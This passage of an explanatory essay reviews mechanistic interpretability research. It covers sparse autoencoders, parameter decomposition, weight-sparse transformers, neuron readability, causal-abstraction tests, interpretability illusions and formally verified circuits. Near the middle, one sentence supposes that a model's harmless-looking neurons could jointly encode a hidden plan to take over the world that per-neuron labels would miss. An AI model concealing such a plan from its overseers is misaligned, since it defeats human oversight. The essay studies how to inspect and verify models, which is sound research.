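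None of these figures includes the dictionary. Including it makes little difference for the SAE. At 8 bits per number, its 25,000 directions take about 154 million bits, and the shorter messages save that much within 39,000 tokens. But it makes a big difference for a lookup table that memorises the activations in the data. With a billion activations, naming an entry takes just 30 bits, so the table looks far better than the SAE if one leaves out the 6,144 bits needed to write each entry down.

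A zip file is short, but people can't read it because the meaning of each part depends on the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active features should be roughly their separate explanations put together. For example, features for "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" should together mean "big blue bouncy ball". Without this property, someone reading a dictionary of 16,384 features might have to learn what each of roughly 134 million pairs means.

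They say that an SAE meets this requirement because its decoder simply adds directions. This test seems too easy, because they say that sending the 768 activations directly also passes it, yet they describe those activations as too entangled to interpret. The rest of the network may also combine features non-additively, as in the absence rules that Friedman and colleagues found.

### Dots, strokes and whole digits

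Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths and sparsity on images of handwritten digits to see which features the shortest code would use. They compared SAEs that rebuilt the images equally well, rounded each feature's strength to about 5 bits, and calculated the code length from how often each feature took each value.

SAEs with many active features per image learned dots and small fragments, and most of their bits encoded how strongly each feature was active. Very sparse SAEs learned features that looked almost like whole digits, and needed many bits to specify which ones were active. The SAE with the shortest code was between these two in sparsity, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

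This result is encouraging because near-whole digits are much like the stored examples in psychologists' exemplar models. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare extremely sparse codes to a nearest-neighbour method, which classifies a new item by finding the most similar stored one. In this case, minimising description length led towards reusable parts rather than templates.

It's weaker evidence about readability. The researchers looked at a random sample of features, from common to rare, and judged the strokes more meaningful. They didn't collect ratings from other people or test whether anyone could predict when a feature would be active. A picture of a whole 7 is at least as easy to recognise as a stroke, but it is less reusable. Digits are also a favourable case because people draw them with strokes. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that description length could partly replace expensive human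 ratings of SAEs, but that would again assume a link between description length and readability.

Counting bits can also discourage an SAE from splitting features needlessly. Suppose French text and cooking each account for 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE with one entry for each could instead use three entries, for French cooking, French without cooking, and cooking without French. The average number of active entries falls from 0.20 to 0.19, so a sparsity penalty favours the split. But if each entry has its own code, the split lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If French and cooking instead overlap on 8% of tokens, the split shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.685 bits per token, and a separate entry for French cooking is worthwhile.

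### Splitting weights into parts

An SAE describes activations but not how the network computes them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights instead. They wrote each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple matrices,

*W* ≈ Σ_c *U*_c *V*_cᵀ

where each term is a rank-one matrix. It measures how strongly the input points in one direction, *V*_c, and writes a proportional amount of another direction, *U*_c, into the output. In the largest matrices of their model, one such part takes 3,840 numbers, while the whole matrix has about 2.4 million.

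There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so training has to select one. For each token, a second network gives every part a causal importance between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means removing the part shouldn't change the output, and an importance of 1 means the part has to stay. Training pushes the importances down so that few parts matter on any one token, with an extra penalty for parts that matter often.

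Bushnaq and colleagues require the output to stay about the same for every combination of strengths, where a part with importance *g* may have any strength from *g* to 1. Only removing all the unimportant parts at once would miss cases where two parts cancel each other out, even though removing just one of them would change the output. The researchers can't try every combination, so they use random ones and some chosen by an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the strengths step by step to make the output as wrong as possible.

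The researchers tried this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The procedure could use up to 38,912 parts, but only 9,972 mattered, and an average of 205 mattered on each token. Many seem easy to describe. One part in the second layer is active on the word "it", and another on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Other parts do two unrelated things, depending on whether the input points along *V*_c or in the opposite direction.

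Bushnaq and colleagues compared the readability of their parts with that of transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. A language model judge saw several texts on which a part was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, their parts scored about as well as transcoders trained to imitate each layer's output. They scored better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

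The new parts are roughly as coherent as those from an established method, according to an AI judge. But the test doesn't show whether anyone could state a rule for a part. Picking out an intruder only requires noticing that the other texts belong together, so a holistic feature could pass easily, just as people can spot a stranger among photographs of one friend.

The number of parts in use hardly depended on how many the researchers allowed. When they varied the limit eightfold, the procedure used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts, excluding very rare ones. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the entries available to them, often by splitting features into narrower ones.

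Bushnaq and colleagues also hand-edited a part that mattered when the model was about to complete an emoticon. They changed the part's output direction so that the model would write "o" next, which worked but had some side effects on other text. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they say they picked an easy case. Still, they understood the part well enough to change it predictably.

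### A lookup table disguised as parts

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to explain why they insist on testing combinations. For every text *x* in the data, the counterexample has a part θₓ that gives the network's exact output for *x* when used alone. This part has an importance of 1 on *x* and 0 on every other text. One more part, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the parts sum to the real weights.

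This decomposition is just a lookup table of the training data. It adds up to the network's weights, reproduces every output and needs only one part per text, so no description could be shorter by that measure. But anyone could construct it without looking inside the network, and it would be useless on new texts.

Testing combinations rules it out, because turning on the parts for other texts would ruin the output for *x*. If a decomposition passes this test, researchers can combine the parts that explain one text with the parts that explain another and still get about the right output for both.

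Their own decomposition only partly passes the test. The table shows how far the adversary could push the model's predictions from the originals by changing only parts that were supposed to be unimportant. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps the adversary takes | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
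| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Assuming natural logarithms, a model that gave each of its 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most about 11, so the predictions after 160 steps are much worse than guessing uniformly.

Random combinations did far less damage, raising the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, so the parts aren't just a lookup table. But some of the supposedly unimportant parts do matter in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, since an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from thousands of unused parts. They don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations safely.

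The computation can be long even when the list of parts is short. The 205 parts that matter on a typical token form about 21,000 pairs, and the network's non-linear functions can make the effect of one part depend on another. Bushnaq and colleagues want short descriptions of the whole computation, and call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy". Their graphs show which parts influence which, but nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone.

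### When does compression guarantee a simpler explanation?

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to state precisely when a shorter decomposition is also easier to explain. They treat a network as a wiring diagram of components, and an explanation as a translation of those components into human terms. Their compositional description length is the right-hand side of

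L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + Σ L(component) + L(translation)

The bits for the wiring and the components make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the network. The bits for the translation are the interpretation complexity, which depends on the reader. The inequality holds because anyone who receives the wiring, the components and the method of translation can work out the explanation, so its shortest description can't need more bits than those three together.

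Their worked example is a small 64-input classifier that identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram.

| Decomposition | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box that does everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate boxes for animal and colour, with a shared connection | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 bits |
| The same, without the shared connection | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 bits |

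In the last version, the colour box no longer receives information from the animal pathway, so a reader can understand each box separately. This simplified example assumes that removing the connection doesn't change the classifier's answers.

Compression doesn't always help like this. The sum of cosines for the modular addition network is far shorter than a table of answers, but a reader who doesn't know trigonometry needs a longer translation. Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, compression lowers the total only if it saves at least as many bits in the representation as it adds to the translation.

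To guarantee this, Gauderis and colleagues assume a code in which a shorter representation never needs a longer translation. Every compression then meets the criterion, but the assumption is very close to the conclusion. The hard part is finding such a code, and designing one requires knowing what people find easy to interpret. They suggest favouring sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical components, in the hope that a capable network relies on regularities that people can also understand. They acknowledge that this is a conjecture, and the code in their own example doesn't have the required property.

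They also need the connections between components to stay manageable. They cite a theorem that any efficiently computable function breaks down into functions of a few variables each, and that the number of these smaller functions grows only polynomially. For a large network, that could still mean billions of components.

The guarantee is also limited because it applies to the right-hand side of the inequality, which is an upper limit on the length of the explanation. Lowering that limit doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation. If a compression leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same, then by the paper's definitions, the explanation on the left doesn't change. The route from the network to the explanation gets shorter instead. That helps a researcher who has to follow the route, but it doesn't prove that compressed networks are readable.

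### Networks trained with few connections

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

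They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as many neurons and other nodes as possible at their average values while keeping the model accurate. The remaining connections form the circuit for that task. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

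The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then uses the detector to find the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person would state this rule as "close with the same kind of mark that opened".

Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of a circuit but call size "only a proxy", so they also worked through three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. One circuit determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Long lists also caused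 mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. A weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each, and so can a larger component. The four main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections, but the circuit uses only 9, so the short description covers only what these components do on this task.

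In one case from these experiments, a longer description came with more readable parts. Gao and colleagues compared models with the same number of non-zero weights but different total sizes. The larger models predicted code better and had smaller circuits, so a person has less to read for each task. But the larger models take more bits to write down, because each non-zero weight could be in more places. Going from one non-zero weight in 100 to one in 1,000 adds about 3.3 bits for each non-zero weight.

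Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. They haven't managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned translations between the two, in the hope of explaining the ordinary models, but those results are preliminary.

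### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

The effort to find better parts may be partly unnecessary if ordinary neurons are readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. According to Cammarata, later improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data.

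In 2023, Cammarata and others interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The model's weights didn't change in those years, and neither did the length of their shortest description. Researchers changed their tools, the concepts they were willing to use and their standard for saying that a neuron has one meaning.

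That standard matters a lot. IBTimes UK describes a language-model neuron that responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata thinks such neurons come to respond to more related inputs during training. Each step makes sense, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing obvious in common, so a rule for the inputs has to list them. Neel Nanda's stricter standard would rule out some of these neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also warns against treating the increase from 1.7% to the 90% that Cammarata estimates for a newer model as a like-for-like improvement.

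In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Described by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix unrelated topics, and an automatic description of when it is active didn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

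So a neuron can need a long rule for when it's active and only one word for what it does. Researchers who describe neurons only by their inputs will miss these short descriptions. However, a reader can't use the one-word description to predict which questions will activate the neuron. The 1% figure also refers to single moments, so a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another would still appear to add only one concept.

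### A manual as long as the network

Even if people can read every part, there may be far too many parts to read. Bushnaq and colleagues found 9,972 parts, each of which takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers to write down. The full list therefore takes between 15 and 38 million numbers, which is about as many as the roughly 28 million in the weight matrices that the parts replace.

Labels are shorter, and ten words for each part would come to about 100,000 words, the length of a novel. But a reader couldn't work out the model's answers from labels like "active on conjunctions", because they leave out the exact directions and how the parts interact. Nanda also worries about what such labels leave out. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could together be part of a plan to take over the world, and readers with a correct label for each neuron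 would still miss the plan.

Some of the length is unavoidable, because a complete explanation can't be shorter than the shortest description of everything the network does. Language models have memorised many facts that don't follow from any rule, and a complete explanation has to list them, as it would the random car labels that Farné and colleagues used.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to read the whole manual at once. For any one token, 205 of the 9,972 parts matter, and naming them takes about 1,400 bits. Neurons give a similar picture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe them as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In a model with 35 billion parameters, they kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token, and the prediction loss rose by just 2.9%. (The model picks different groups of neurons for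 different tokens, and the 4,096 are those in the chosen groups.)

This reply is partly right, since people use dictionaries and legal codes without reading them from cover to cover. But even the labels for one page can be too many to read. If an SAE has 64 active features per token, a page of 500 tokens has 32,000 labels for a single layer. Leaving out the less important parts also makes the model less accurate. When Bushnaq and colleagues used only the parts with some importance on each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

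Readers also need to know which parts matter for a given text. In Bushnaq and colleagues' method, a second neural network selects those parts using the activations of the first. Someone can run both networks on a text and get a short list of the parts that mattered, but can't predict the list for a new text just by reading descriptions of the parts.

It is also unclear whether these lists stay short as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of ordinary models tested. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

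## How can one check that an extracted rule is what the network computes?

A short rule is of little use if it is false, and reading it is not enough to tell. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be true. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's too. For example, `(a + b) % 113` is only behaviourally faithful to the modular addition network, which gets the same answers by rotating angles.

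Researchers can compare a rule with the network on ordinary inputs, compare them on unusual inputs, change the network's internal state and see whether the rule predicts the result, or prove a statement about every input in some range. Each check is generally stronger and harder to carry out than the one before it.

### Ordinary inputs

The simplest check is to draw inputs at random and count how often the rule and the network disagree. If they agree on every one of 3,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. But people who interpret neurons often look only at the inputs with the highest activations, which aren't a random sample.

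Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading those top examples can be. They studied BERT, a language model from 2018, using four collections of sentences. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia collection, its top sentences described historical events, and many began with a date. In novels, its top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

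Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. They also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, which nobody had any reason to think were meaningful. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

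Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and that neighbouring sentences tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to resemble each other. A short rule based on one collection partly describes that collection, so the researchers recommend testing rules on several.

In 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence scores had high error rates.

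### Unusual inputs

A rule can pass a fair random test and still fail on inputs unlike those in the test. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. They then simplified part of each network, as researchers often do before interpreting it, and compared the simplified version with the original.

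One simplification kept only four dimensions of the numbers that determine what the second attention layer attends to. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new arrangements.

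Another simplification made the layer attend to a single position. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so it would have made the network look more reliable than it was. The original was right about 75% of the time on those deeper brackets. The researchers also found that simplified versions of larger networks trained on Java code were less faithful on other programming languages.

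Later researchers built such tests into their methods. One method required a decompiled program to match its network on at least 90% of inputs, including strings up to three times as long as those in training. But someone has to think of the right unusual inputs. For example, an absence rule, such as the one about "twitter" in web addresses, shows up only in texts that contain the suppressing word.

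Even testing a rule on every possible input can't show that it is explanatorily faithful. If the modular addition network makes no mistakes, the one-line program and the sum of cosines both match its output on every input.

### Changing one intermediate step

A rule with intermediate steps also predicts what should happen if someone changes one of those steps. For example, when we add 27 and 64 by the school method, the ones digits add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The tens digits add up to 8, and the carry makes 9, so the answer is 91. Adding 18 and 11 gives 29, with a carry of 0. If we replace the carry in the first sum with the carry from the second, the tens digit stays at 8 and the answer becomes 81.

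To test whether a network uses this method, a researcher runs the network on both sums. They take the part of the activations that seems to hold the carry in the second run, copy it into the first run, and let the first run finish. If the network then answers 81, it has behaved as the rule predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer. If the predictions hold for all pairs of inputs and all intermediate steps, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network. This test can reject a rule that gives the right answers through steps the network doesn't use.

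A single neuron may not encode the carry, so researchers usually also need a mapping φ from the activations *h* to new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold the carry. The researcher applies φ to the activations from both runs, swaps that coordinate, and converts the result back with φ⁻¹. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains φ to make the swaps give the predicted answers, which is the same kind of result that the test is meant to check.

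### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether tests like these leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits that each computed exclusive-or perfectly without the rest of the network. There were on average about 536 ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, or over 45,000 in total. The study also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every activation swap gave the answer the algorithm predicted. It found 159 such mappings, including some for each algorithm.

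Most of these explanations contradict each other. For example, one could compute exclusive-or as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". Both give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, so at most one can describe what a given set of neurons does.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number. That is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but nobody can list all the explanations for a network that large.

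Choosing the shortest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different explanation. The minimum description length (MDL) principle supports that doubt, because each extra bit only halves an explanation's probability. An explanation that is three bits longer is still an eighth as probable as the shorter one.

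Méloux and colleagues note that having several explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. But a perfect score on these tests is not enough to show that a rule is the one the network uses.

### The mapping has a length too

A flexible enough mapping makes the swap test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the mapping, almost any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.

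The proof works because the activations then contain all the information in the input. The mapping can recover the input from them, calculate any intermediate step of any algorithm, and produce new activations that make the network give the required answer. The network itself only has to store the input and produce the output.

This also happens in practice. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate step records the order of the names. With a small neural network as the mapping, the swaps worked perfectly even in Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The mapping failed on names that were not in its training data, so a test on unfamiliar names would have revealed the problem.

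Many researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings, which can rotate and stretch the activations but do little computing of their own. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a large pretrained language model that stored such intermediate steps non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store them non-linearly, so allowing only linear mappings could lead researchers to reject a true rule.

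Sutter, Minder and colleagues see no principled way to trade off a mapping's complexity against its accuracy. They mention earlier researchers who used the MDL principle for a similar problem, and it suggests an answer here. The length to minimise is

L(rule) + L(mapping) + L(mistakes)

Suppose a researcher makes 20,000 swaps, each with two equally likely answers. Listing the required answers takes 20,000 bits. A mapping that is a single direction in a layer of 1,024 neurons takes about 8,200 bits at eight bits per number. If the rule takes 50 bits and the network gives the predicted answer 95% of the time, recording the mistakes takes about 5,700 bits. The total is about 14,000 bits, which is less than the list. A mapping with a million weights takes eight million bits, enough to store all the answers 400 times over, so even a perfect score is poor evidence for the rule.

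With ten million swaps, however, the large mapping would also be shorter than the list, even for a network with random weights. The relevant comparison is therefore between the mappings that trained and untrained networks need. If training makes a much shorter mapping possible, the trained network must be doing part of the computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues saw this in the largest Pythia model they tested. With random weights, it needed a complex mapping. During training, simpler mappings became good enough, and by the end a linear one was nearly perfect.

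A rule can therefore look short because the mapping contains much of the description. "The model checks the order of the names" is a short explanation, but if finding that step in the network takes a million weights, the explanation doesn't show that the network has a short description. The mapping's length, like the rule's, depends on the description language.

### Short mappings can mislead too

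Counting the length of the mapping doesn't catch every false rule. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) made up a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("the man is" but "the woman are"). They found a linear mapping through which swaps made a Pythia model appear to follow this rule.

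The trick combines two unrelated directions. Suppose one coordinate records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another controls whether the verb is plural. "Man" is at (−1, 0) and "woman" is at (1, 0). If a researcher replaces only the position of "man" along the diagonal between the two axes with that of "woman", "man" moves to (0, 1). The plural coordinate is now 1, although it was 0 for both words. Stretched far enough, this move changes the verb.

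The researchers found the same problem with the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. A pure rotation couldn't locate the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping seemed to. That mapping had combined a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one and a direction that raises or lowers the answer by ten. When the researchers removed both directions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, down from 99.1%. Addition therefore hardly seems to depend on these directions, although other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

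Researchers disagree about when such a result is an illusion. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar effect, in which a swap works by activating a normally dormant pathway. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. Whichever definition one prefers, it makes sense to combine swaps with ablation, because a swap shows that changing a direction can change the answer, while ablation shows whether the network needs it.

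Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose rule they already know. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, say they know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. They tested two methods for finding a circuit's connections on transformers trained to carry out known RASP programs. On a typical network, both methods scored a random connection from the circuit higher than a random one from outside it about 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the methods can find a built-in circuit, but ordinary training may produce less tidy circuits.

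### Proofs that use the mechanism

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%, and the researchers tried to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

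Running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs proves its exact accuracy. This takes no understanding of the network, but the work grows rapidly with longer inputs. To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out the mechanism. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Each step up in value multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number five below the largest gets nearly 500 times less attention than the largest.

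The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position. Gross and colleagues used this to prove that if the network is right whenever the input contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right when the input contains several others. They therefore had to check only combinations of three numbers, at most 262,144 of them. They assumed the worst case for the order of the numbers, although order barely affects the real network.

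To shorten the proof further, they grouped all the numbers well below the largest and assumed the worst case for them. This is safe because the head gives these numbers little attention. They also replaced the full table of attention scores with a simple pattern in which attention depends only on the size of the number, and bounded the error this could cause.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
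|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and treat parts separately | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they assume the worst case wherever they skip a calculation. The networks are all about 99.9% accurate, and the gap between that and the guaranteed accuracy comes from cases where the proof can't rule out an error. Some other short proofs, with cruder limits on the errors, guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million.

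The length of a proof is different from the length of the rule. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" is one short sentence, but the proof also has to cover everything the sentence leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same length, those for networks closer to the simple attention pattern tended to give stronger guarantees. The strength of the guarantee therefore also measures how faithful the explanation is. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers can use this approach to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism.

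These proofs are about accuracy, so they don't directly prove that the network uses a particular mechanism. Trying every input, for example, proves the accuracy without identifying any mechanism. But a short proof with a good guarantee works only if the weights have the structure the proof relies on, so it is much better evidence for the mechanism than showing that the rule's outputs match the network's.

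### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is noise with no structure that anyone understands. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add an error of 0.01, with random signs. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is usually around 1. Someone who can't show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 100, which is what the errors would add up to if they all had the same sign.

Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. A simple approximation of the final product has only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too high, and the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. They could multiply out the matrices to show that the errors cancel, but a short proof has to avoid that calculation.

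Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why a network's small departures from a rule don't build up. If so, a network could follow a simple rule almost perfectly and still have no short proof that it does. Bushnaq and colleagues had a related difficulty when their adversary combined thousands of supposedly unimportant parts. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would make the conclusion less certain.

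### Circuits with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) proved that the outputs of circuits in small image networks differ from the full network's by less than a limit δ for every image within a small distance ε of the images they started from. They put a copy of the circuit next to the network, gave both the same input, and used verification software to bound the difference between their outputs.

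They compared these circuits with circuits from an ordinary search, which had tested them only on sample images. Each circuit was for a batch of three images, and the table gives averages over at least 100 batches. The "parts" are neurons in the digit network and image filters in the other networks.

| Images | Parts in the network | Parts in a circuit from the ordinary search | Share of those that held for all nearby images | Parts in a proven circuit | Minutes per proven circuit |
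|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 |

Most circuits from the ordinary search failed on some inputs close to the images used to find them. The proven circuits had one to three more parts on average, so the ordinary circuits were slightly too short to be right.

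The result also depends on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. Researchers often set them to zero or to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse transformers. Hadad and colleagues instead tested circuits against any values those parts could take on nearby images. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test.

They also distinguish a circuit that can't lose any parts from the shortest possible circuit. In one of their examples, a network has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs the exclusive-or of six parts. The first part is *x*₂, the second and third are both *x*₁, the fourth and fifth are both the exclusive-or of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the sixth is always 0. The repeated parts cancel, so the output is *x*₂. The second and fourth parts together also give *x*₂, and neither can be left out, but the first part gives *x*₂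 by itself. A search that starts with all six parts and removes one at a time would drop only the sixth and stop at five, because removing any other single part changes the output.

The guarantees for these circuits cover only small changes to three images, so a new photograph of the same traffic sign may fall outside them. The networks are also tiny. The largest has 72 parts, whereas even the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart has nearly 10,000 that matter. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verification software improves, but acknowledge that current techniques are still limited for state-of-the-art models.
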